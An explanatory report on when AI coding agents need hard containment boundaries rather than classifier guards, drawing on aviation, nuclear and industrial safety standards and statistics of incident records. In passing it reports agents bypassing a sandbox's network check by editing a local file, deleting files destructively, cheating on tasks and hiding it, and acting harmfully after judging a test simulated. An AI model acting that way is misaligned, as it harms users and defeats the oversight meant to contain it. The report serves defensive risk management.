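An investor who backed thousands of independent players in the first game could collect the high average. But each player has only one sequence of rounds, and so does a company. The investor's protection depends on the players failing separately, so if thousands of companies run the same agent and a faulty update affects them all, the investor may lose everything too.

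Suppose one irreversible deletion in 1,000 destroys data that the company cannot operate without. At 12 deletions a year, the chance of this is 1.2% a year, or about 11% over ten years. If the company is worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $12 million a year, the same as from six ordinary deletions. The company could pay for six ordinary deletions out of its yearly revenue, but it would not survive losing the data it needs to operate.

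It can instead set a ceiling on the chance of ruin over the whole period it cares about, then choose the cheapest arrangement that stays below that ceiling. If it accepts a 1% chance over ten years, the yearly chance can be at most about 0.1%. A guard that misses 11% of harmful actions slightly exceeds this ceiling, with a 1.3% chance over ten years. The boundary lowers the ten-year chance to about 0.01%.

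*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections available later in the same run. If that action was a mistake, the harm then includes damage from later steps that the agent can no longer put right.

### What aviation requires

Aircraft engineers use both a probability limit and a design rule. In the United States, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets the current rule for the systems of large aircraft. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure.

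FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, gives approximate limits for each level of severity.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Slightly lower safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Significantly lower safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
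| Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and not from any single failure |

The first three rows work much like expected loss, in that worse outcomes must be rarer. The last row adds a condition that no calculated probability can satisfy.

The one-in-a-billion figure, which never applied to single failures, comes from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one per billion flight hours.

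Under the guidance, designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". The FAA does not rely on the numbers alone because the calculations depend on uncertain data and assumptions, and because a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Designers may disregard a single failure only when any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, and they may not use probabilities to argue this.

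The FAA also counts any set of failures as one if the designers can't show that they are independent. By this standard, an agent and a classifier that misread a request in the same way count as a single failure. Adding a second classifier built on a similar model would not satisfy the rule, but restricting which files the agent can access might, because a misleading request doesn't affect how the operating system checks a file path.

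An additional rule covers catastrophes that require two failures, one of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight. One of its requirements is that the manufacturer show that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no higher than one in 1,000. A boundary that has opened without anyone noticing is a hidden failure. If the company's boundary has a 1% chance of opening during a year and stays open for a month, it is open about 0.08% of the time on average, within the limit. If nobody noticed for a year, it would be open about 1% of the time, ten times the limit.

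The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from its numerical rule on failure probabilities because manufacturers can't realistically calculate how often jams happen. Manufacturers must instead assume that a jam will happen and show that the aircraft can still land safely. A company that can't measure how often its agents will do something harmful could likewise assume that they will, and limit the damage.

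The aviation rules sometimes let manufacturers choose between tolerating a failure and preventing it. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine power to slow an aircraft after landing, can be disastrous if they deploy in flight. A manufacturer can either show that the aircraft would remain controllable if this happened, or assume that it would crash, in which case the reverser must meet both the probability limit and the ban on single failures. A consultancy objected to the second option, citing three recent incidents, but the FAA kept it because no reverser had deployed in any of them.

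### What nuclear and industrial standards require

Nuclear engineers use the term "practical elimination" for accidents that a design must rule out. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves it for sequences of events that could cause a large or early release of radiation and that no reasonable measures could mitigate. The designer must show that the sequence is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

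The IAEA prefers physical impossibility, but accepts that designers can demonstrate it only in very specific cases. The demonstration can't depend on equipment that has to operate or on people who have to act. Designers can't make a sudden break in the reactor vessel physically impossible, for example. Because no safety system could cope with such a break, they have to justify excluding it through the quality of the materials, manufacture and inspection throughout the vessel's life.

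A low estimated probability can support the argument that an accident has been practically eliminated, but it isn't enough on its own. The IAEA's main reason is that engineers have limited knowledge of what happens physically in a severe accident, so their models may leave out something important. Designers who meet a numerical target still have to analyse the accident further and add reasonable protection. An emergency plan is also still needed after an accident has been practically eliminated.

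A sandbox would not count as physical impossibility under this guidance, because it depends on software running correctly and on somebody configuring it. The company would instead have to show that a failure was extremely unlikely, which the guidance also accepts. Keeping a copy of vital data on a disk with no connection to anything the agents can reach comes closer to physical impossibility.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) covers industrial safety systems, such as one that automatically shuts down a chemical process. It limits how much reliability a designer may claim for a single system. If the system acts only occasionally, the designer may claim a failure probability no lower than one in 100,000 each time it has to act. If it acts often or continuously, the designer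 may claim a rate no lower than one dangerous failure per billion hours.

According to the IEC, these limits are what designers can achieve with relatively complex systems. Designers can measure how often a component wears out, but they generally can't measure the probability of systematic failures, such as those caused by a design mistake. The standard therefore adds requirements for how engineers design, test and maintain the system.

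If the company applied the first limit, it could claim at best that a single boundary lets through one attempt in 100,000. That rate would be more than adequate for 12 accidental deletions a year, but if agents made a million attempts a year to find a way around the boundary, ten would get through. The company would need a second, independent barrier to justify a stronger claim.

### The case against guarantees

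The most obvious objection to guarantees is that they can reduce useful work, which is also worth a lot. If each of the company's developers costs $200,000 a year, a boundary that reduced their output by just over 6% would cost more than all 12 deletions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but it would matter if auto mode caused even a small part of the difference.

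Blocked work can also cause harm, such as a longer outage. Canada's aviation authority similarly told the FAA that safety design has to balance protecting against malfunctions with making sure a system works when needed. The FAA agreed that availability matters but replied that other rules already required it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public complaints about coding agents, describes a user who had explicitly agreed to a review by another agent. The software blocked the review anyway because the user's consent arrived through another task's output.

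These drawbacks are a reason to make boundaries narrow. A file boundary that blocks only writes outside the workspace doesn't interfere with most of a developer's work. It can also save time, because a company that trusts the boundary can interrupt its developers less often. Anthropic argues that not using agents now means giving up so much that the main question is how to limit the damage they could do.

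Relaxing oversight, though, makes the company more vulnerable if the boundary doesn't work. Suppose it installs a boundary, trusts it enough to remove its guard, and later discovers that the boundary never covered links between folders. If links had caused all its deletions, it would still have 12 a year, about nine times the 1.3 it would have had if it had kept the guard and never built the boundary.

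Two reported cases show such misplaced trust. By Alderson's account, one OpenAI sandbox allowed connections to any address in Microsoft's cloud-storage domain but didn't check where the address led, so agents edited a local file to make an approved-looking name point wherever they wanted. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes a coding agent that deleted a branch of a project twice while the interface showed fourteen rules as active.

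In its nuclear guidance, the IAEA says that having several levels of protection does not justify weakening any of them. The company should therefore keep its guard for actions where a failed boundary would be disastrous, and test the boundary regularly. A long record without incidents can encourage false confidence as easily as a boundary can.

A boundary can also move harm elsewhere. If it is too inconvenient, developers may run the forbidden commands themselves or give agents more powerful accounts. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Agents also try other actions when one fails. In another case from *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, an agent failed to move some folders and then deleted the originals, destroying five project directories that had no backup.

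The company should therefore judge a boundary by the total number of deletions, including those by people, not just those its agents cause. It should also give developers a safe way to do legitimate work, such as asking a separate program to delete old data after a delay, so that they have less reason to work around the boundary.

The last objection is that treating some losses as unlimited would forbid everything. If a loss is infinite, even a one in a trillion chance of it makes the expected loss infinite. The company could not use agents or employ people, since either might delete the data. A boundary would not help, because it might fail. A safe arrangement and a reckless one would have the same infinite expected loss, so the company could not use expected loss to choose between them.

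This objection is correct, but containment doesn't require treating any loss as infinite. The company can set a finite limit on the probability of ruin and compare it with the risk of doing the work another way. The three engineering standards also limit which failures need the strictest treatment. The FAA lets designers ignore failures that no experienced person would expect, and the IAEA applies practical elimination only to severe consequences that nobody could reasonably mitigate.

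*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) turns this approach into a formal rule. Software first removes every action that breaks a hard limit or exceeds a risk ceiling, and the agent then chooses the most useful of the actions that remain. No benefit can justify a forbidden action. But the ceiling applies to one action at a time. If it were one in 10 million, every action in the running example could pass, and the company would still lose data 12 times a year. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total risk.

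### Making a loss smaller or reversible

Before deciding between a guard and a boundary, the company should check whether it can reduce the harm a wrong action would do. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the affected files or settings before any destructive action. In the event tree for the running example, five deletions a month reached outside a workspace, and one in five of those was permanent. If automatic copies cut the permanent share to one in 100, the company would have 0.6 permanent deletions a year instead of 12, and its expected annual loss would fall from $24 million to $1.2 million.

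This works only if the agent can't damage the copies and the copies include the right files, such as any live files that folder links point to. Copies can't undo effects outside the company. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as sending an email or publishing a message.

Reversibility is hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. An AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 of them, and only 75 of those ratings matched the original classification. In experiments with files, code histories and databases, Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depended on what had been saved beforehand and what had changed since. The company should therefore test whether it can restore the data rather than rely on a tool's reversibility label.

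Another option is to limit how much an agent can do in one run. *RATION* (2026) describes conventional software that checks each action against a policy and keeps a running total of quantities such as risk. The software can stop an agent when the total gets too high, even if each action looks acceptable by itself. In the September 2026 case, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so a limit of 500 files would have stopped it after just over a second. The counter would have to track individual files, because one command can delete thousands. A limit like this can reduce the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't make deletions less frequent.

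### Sorting the agents' actions

The company can sort each type of action by asking four questions in order:

1. Can it undo the action, using copies that the agent can't reach? If so, and the remaining loss is small, a guard is usually enough.
2. Could the loss end the company, or seriously harm people outside it? If so, expected loss alone can't justify relying on a guard.
3. Has the company measured the failure rate well enough to compare the expected loss with the cost of a boundary? If not, it should assume the highest rate compatible with its record.
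4. Can a boundary block the harm without blocking the task itself? If not, and the loss would be intolerable, a person should do the task.

Leaving a dangerous task to people can be safer even if they make more mistakes than agents, because they do it much less often. If an engineer performs 20 dangerous operations a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the yearly risk is 0.2%. If agents perform 100,000 such operations a year, each a hundred times safer, the yearly risk is almost 10%. The agent can still prepare the work, but the engineer has to carry it out rather than just approve the agent's command, because people often approve dangerous commands.

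Anthropic applies both ideas to some extent. It designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending private data outside, so users who want to do this must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. This rule still depends on the classifier recognising the data, so it isn't hard containment. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. In April 2026 it held back an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the potential damage too great.

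The table applies the four questions to a coding company like the one in the running example. The judgements about size and measurability would differ elsewhere.

| Action | Reversible? | Size of loss | Can the company measure the rate? | Is a boundary available? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files in the workspace | Yes, from copies kept elsewhere | Up to a day's work | Yes, mistakes are common | Not without stopping the work | Reliability suffices |
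| Sending routine emails to customers | No | Small for each email | Yes | Partly, through a daily limit | Reliability suffices, with a limit on the total |
| Changing a live database | Usually, if the company has tested its copies | Hours of disruption | Partly | Yes, through a separate test database | Containment by default, with a person making urgent repairs |
| Deleting files outside the workspace | Often not | $2 million on average, possibly far more | Only an upper bound | Yes, a file boundary | Containment needed |
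| Handling passwords or private data | No, once they have leaked | Large, and partly borne by others | No, attackers choose how often to try | Yes, outside credentials and network limits | Containment needed |
| Running cyberattack exercises | No, if they reach real systems | Large, and borne by others | No | Yes, machines with no internet connection | Containment needed |
| Erasing the last backup of vital data | No | Could end the company | No | No, the task requires the dangerous access | Do not delegate |
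| Granting full control of all the company's systems | Only if nobody has misused it yet | Could end the company | No | No, the task requires the dangerous access | Do not delegate |

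## Whether falling incident rates justify relaxing containment

Suppose the company installs the file boundary, and over the next two years its agents cause fewer incidents of every kind. The boundary still costs $3.3 million a year, mostly in developers' lost time, and the developers ask the company to loosen it.

It is reasonable to ask for containment to be relaxed as incident rates fall. A boundary is worth its burden only while the risk is high enough, and a company that kept one regardless of its records would be ignoring evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, criticise the IEC's industrial safety standard for a similar rigidity. The standard accepts a record of past operation only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. They argue that small changes seldom make a system much less reliable, so an old record should lose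 some, but not all, of its weight after a change.

Fewer interruptions also let agents do work they otherwise couldn't. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, but an approval prompt at 11 p.m. would have stopped that run.

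### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

The best precedent comes from twin-engine airliners. If one engine stops, the crew flies to a suitable airport on the other engine. Regulators once kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, according to Defense Daily, and later allowed 180 minutes and more. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets out how a manufacturer can use a service record to qualify for the longer distances. The world fleet with the same combination of aircraft and engine must normally have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours, and its average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months must be low enough for the distance.

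| Longest flight to an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must also list corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. A separate regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the fleet's rate to stay within the limits after approval.

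This approach works because engine shutdowns are rare but common enough to count. A single shutdown seldom hurts anyone, so regulators can learn from shutdowns before an aircraft loses both engines. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute diversions, a twin-engine aircraft has a shutdown about once in 25,000 flight hours. The chance that the other engine then stops during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. If the engines fail independently, the aircraft loses both about once in 420 million flight hours. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the lower rate that Defense Daily says the fleet had reached, it would lose both about once in 1.7 billion flight hours.

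Contaminated fuel, or the same maintenance mistake on both engines, would make the engine failures dependent. The FAA therefore requires more than a low shutdown rate. The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and the manufacturer must fly a test diversion with one engine out. Unless the fleet's shutdown rate is already low enough, the manufacturer must also show that it has an effective fix for every past shutdown whose cause it can identify and feasibly fix.

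The minimum record doesn't prove that an aircraft meets the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, because five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000. The FAA accepts that uncertainty at the start and can use the continuing limit to correct a mistake later. This is tolerable because the first sign of a mistake would probably be too many engine shutdowns rather than a crash.

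The company's equivalent of an engine shutdown is a deletion outside the workspace that a backup repairs. The event tree had four of these a month, enough to show a trend within a year or two. If they became much rarer, the company could consider loosening its limits on actions that backups can repair. That still wouldn't justify giving agents access to the backups, just as no shutdown rate would justify building an airliner with only one engine.

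### How far ahead a clean record reaches

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much future operation a clean record can support. Its main example is self-driving vehicles, whose makers start with a few cars and add more as the record grows.

Engineers first state how confident they are, before any operation, that the system has no fault that could cause the harm. Call this P. Suppose the system then completes some amount of work without harm. The chance that it will complete k times as much again without harm is at least the smallest possible value of

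(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. With P = 92% and k = 5, that value is about 0.7, and a clean year would support 95% confidence that the next five years will also be clean if activity stays at the same level.

The method suits the company's file boundary better than its agents, because a small, well-tested barrier might have no faults, and nobody could credibly claim that of a language model. The next table assumes that nothing has got through the boundary for a year and that the company wants 99% confidence that nothing will.

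| Confidence before that year that the boundary has no gap | How far ahead the company can be 99% confident |
|---|---|
| 53% | 2 weeks |
| 86% | 10 weeks |
| 96% | 1 year |
| 98% | 5 years |

As with the other Bayesian methods, most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the initial confidence. But the company does not need assurance for the boundary's whole lifetime at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a new aircraft type, when few are flying, and that experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

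The period in the table depends on how much work the agents do. If the company's agents became ten times as active, a year of confidence would shrink to about five weeks. If their activity had instead grown steadily from zero, a year without incidents would support confidence for only about five more months.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that failures are independent, and that somebody would have noticed any harm. A single failure proves that the system had a fault, so the method then gives no confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in a system's life, when even one serious accident would be alarming.

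Later work allows for some change in operating conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a clean record from winter that starts operating in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones. Adding the winter record to 200 clean summer scenarios raised confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%, and a longer winter record would have added little more.

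An agent's past record can justify a new situation only if that situation is at least as safe as the old one, and loosening a boundary makes it more dangerous. Salako and colleagues point out that when engineers add an independent safety device to a system, any case that defeats the new version would also have defeated the old one. Removing a boundary does the reverse, because it leaves every existing harm possible and allows new ones. A clean record with a boundary in place therefore supports continuing to run the agent with that boundary, but it is almost no evidence about how safe the agent would be without it.

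### Whether the rate has fallen at all

Suppose the company counted 12 incidents last year and four this year, with the same exposure in both. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 16 incidents would have been equally likely to happen in either year, as in 16 tosses of a coin. The chance of four or fewer in the second year would be

(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 ≈ 0.04

This is a one-sided p-value. If the agents were no safer, a fall at least this large would happen by luck about once in 26 times. That does not mean there is a 96% chance they are safer. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 8% to 110% of the old one, so the data are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a slight deterioration.

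If exposure differs between the years, the test must use a coin weighted in proportion to exposure. If the agents had taken twice as many exposed actions in the second year, the p-value would be about 0.0008, which is strong evidence of a lower rate. If they had taken only a third as many, four incidents would be exactly the number expected at an unchanged rate.

Bursts of related incidents weaken the evidence for a falling rate. If the incidents came in groups of four, each group with a shared cause, the company had three independent events in the first year and one in the second, which gives a p-value of 0.31.

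The calculation also assumes that the company chose this comparison before seeing the numbers. A company that tracks ten kinds of incident, none of which is becoming rarer, has up to a 32% chance of seeing a fall this convincing in at least one of them. If it then asks to relax the boundary for that kind of incident, it is mostly responding to chance.

The test is nearly useless for the rarest outcomes, because a fall to zero gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the earlier period had at least five incidents. A company that had one catastrophic loss last year and none this year has learned almost nothing about whether its agents improved.

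Even a proven fall in incidents may not justify relaxing containment. After a year with four incidents, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 9.2 a year, while the company's target for irreversible deletions allows about 0.01 a year. The agents could be much safer than before and still have an incident rate hundreds of times too high to run without the boundary.

### Whether the total has fallen

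A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If the failure rate in the running example fell tenfold, to one in 100 million, but the company's agents took a hundred times as many actions, expected deletions would rise from 12 a year to 120. The company could truthfully report a 90% drop in its failure rate without revealing that increase.

As the incident rate falls, the number of actions is likely to rise, because reliability encourages use. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The company should therefore forecast how much activity will grow if it relaxes a boundary, and multiply the new number of actions by the new incident rate to estimate total incidents.

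### Other reasons for a falling count

The boundary itself may be keeping incidents low. Suppose a company's agents tried to delete files outside their workspaces 12 times in each of the past two years, and the boundary stopped every attempt. The company would have recorded no such deletions, but removing the boundary would allow 12 a year.

Blocked attempts are therefore better evidence than incidents. They need interpretation, since an agent may retry one failed command 20 times, and some blocked commands would have been harmless. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code session records since mid-May 2026 include at least one action that auto mode denied, according to Vorwerck. Some of those denials were probably mistakes, but the figure suggests that Gusto can't credit its agents alone for a good record.

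Even a log with no blocked attempts can't justify removing protection against the worst outcomes. If agents made no harmful attempts in a year, the 95% upper bound on their rate would still be about three a year by the rule of three, which is about 300 times the company's target.

A falling count can also mean that people notice fewer incidents. If agents made 12 deletions in each of two years, and users reported all of them the first year but only one in three the second, reports would fall from 12 to four with no change in the agents. Asking the agents to report their own incidents doesn't solve this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would admit to cheating on tasks and found that the models did so inconsistently, describing what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

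Fewer incidents can also do more total harm if each one is worse. Twelve deletions at $2 million each cost $24 million, while four at $10 million each cost $40 million. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, but the problem could still get worse if newer models learn more effective ways to cheat.

### What newer models show

A new model can be much safer than the last. In Anthropic's simulation of the malicious-package incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning seen in the original incident, which may explain part of the improvement.

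The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in this test it was. On the real internet they might behave better, or they might wrongly conclude that it was a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Either way, a fall from 80% to 30% is less than a threefold improvement. The newer models would still be far too likely to cause serious harm if another of Anthropic's exercises went online by mistake, so good behaviour can't replace isolation.

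Anthropic did not relax any boundary or guard because of this result. It strengthened the isolation of its test environments, added monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also found that auto mode's classifier would have been a useful second layer, blocking two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth but missing the third.

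Newer versions of a model don't necessarily improve. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, cheating meant taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or one that the rules banned. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the three results show no clear trend.

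Differences between models can be far larger. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. If a company switched from Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its agents could cheat almost 80 times as often, and the company could not have predicted the increase from its record with Astra.

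In one scenario, which closely resembles the running example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of generated files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Cheating of this kind matters for containment because the agent already had the access it needed.

The tracker's rates can't replace the company's own, because Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat rather than how often they destroy data. Even the best result, one run in 125, is far too high for the company to learn anything from it about a one-in-ten-million event. The tracker compares models and includes no case of a company loosening a boundary or a guard. The company can use it mainly to see how much can change when it switches models.

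### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way a good record can mislead. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though its engineers knew of a problem with the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, which the design was never supposed to allow. Each time, the shuttle came back safely, and engineers and managers concluded that this much damage was an acceptable risk. On the Challenger launch, the 25th shuttle flight, a seal failed and all seven people on board died.

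Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, but had changed what they regarded as normal in small steps, and each safe flight seemed to confirm the previous step. The safe flights were weak evidence, because by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of about one in eight.

ETOPS also let aircraft take more risk after a good record, but the FAA set the permitted engine shutdown rate beforehand, and a rate above that limit counts against the aircraft. NASA decided that damage was acceptable after seeing it. A company can guard against this by writing down what would make it tighten a boundary before it loosens one.

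Something similar may be happening with agents, although the evidence is indirect. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many users probably wanted to save time, but few are likely to have measured a failure rate first, and every week without an accident makes a broad rule seem safer.

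### What Anthropic relaxed in 2026

Anthropic relaxed a hard boundary when it gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Before, no mistake by the model could have caused such an outage, but afterwards the company relied partly on the model's behaviour to prevent one. Anthropic justifies this by citing better safeguards, better training and more productive developers, rather than a measured outage rate or a limit set in advance.

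Relaxing containment may still be right. Engineers can usually restart a service, so a company can compare the expected cost of outages with the value of the agents' work. The same argument would not justify giving agents access to the only copy of important data.

Auto mode is a different case, because Anthropic replaced one guard with another. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans used the classifier by default instead of asking the user. Large business customers could choose when to switch, which gave their administrators time to review the change. The sandbox and any rules forbidding particular commands still apply in auto mode.

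Anthropic also had better evidence for this change than a falling number of incidents, because it had tested human reviewers and the classifier on the same dangerous commands. This comparison avoids most of the problems described above, since differences in exposure, detection and severity affect both equally. It can show that one is better than the other on those commands, but not that either is good enough to replace a boundary.

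Some customers relaxed supervision for ordinary work but kept stricter limits where mistakes would be worst. Nuro's engineers use settings that forbid recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

### Relaxing one permission at a time

Suppose the company's developers want agents to write to a shared folder of generated files, which lies outside their workspaces. Automatic copies of the folder are stored where agents can't reach them. A wrong deletion would cost about $5,000 in lost work, and the new permission would save half the time that developers lose to the boundary, worth about $1.1 million a year. All these figures are invented. The company could proceed as follows:

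1. **Log what the boundary blocks.** For at least a month, record each attempt to write outside a workspace, which files it would have affected and whether a working copy existed. Treat repeated attempts at the same action as one. The log shows which blocked work was legitimate and whether harmful attempts are becoming rarer.
2. **Set the required bound in advance.** The company might accept 50 wrong deletions a year in the shared folder, costing $250,000. It should write down this number, how it will detect deletions and when it will review the results.
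3. **Relax one permission for a small share of agents.** Start with 1% of them for two weeks, to catch obvious problems cheaply, then expand to a larger share.
4. **Keep irreversible outcomes excluded.** The boundary stays in place around the backups and everything else outside the workspaces.
5. **Define a trigger for reversal.** Decide which events will restore the old boundary, and make sure that software can restore it immediately.
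6. **Restart the count when the model or the task changes.** An update to the model or a new kind of work sends the permission back to the 1% stage.

To show with 95% confidence that the full fleet would cause no more than 50 wrong deletions a year, the company needs about 7.2 million actions without a wrong deletion. How long this takes depends on how many agents have the permission.

| Share of agents with the permission | Time needed without a wrong deletion |
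|---|---|
| 1% | 6 years |
| 10% | 7 months |
| 50% | 6 weeks |
| 100% | 3 weeks |

At 1% or 10%, the company would probably change models before it finished the trial. At 50% it could finish in time, and the larger share is acceptable because backups can repair the damage. But even agents that cause only ten wrong deletions a year would fail the test 45% of the time. A longer trial that allows one or two wrong deletions would reject fewer good agents.

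A sensible trigger might be three wrong deletions in a month, or one that the backups can't repair. With half the agents taking part, the three-deletion trigger would go off in less than 1% of months for a fleet that would cause ten wrong deletions a year, and in about 79% of months for a fleet that would cause 100, twice the limit.

The same procedure would not work for irreversible deletions, because a small trial limits the damage only when the company can recover from the failures it is measuring. If the company removed the whole boundary for 1% of its agents and had no other guard, it would have an 11% chance of a permanent deletion within a year, compared with its target of 1%. Proving that the full fleet met the target would still take about 36 billion clean actions.

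When the company restarts the count for a new model, it can still use what it has learned by having the model replay old work and repeat the tests that earlier models failed. The FAA lets a new combination of aircraft and engine qualify for longer routes with 15,000 engine-hours in service instead of 250,000, but only if the manufacturer also completes a demanding programme of design analysis and testing. The company could likewise accept a shorter trial for a new model that had passed more tests, provided it decided beforehand which tests would count.
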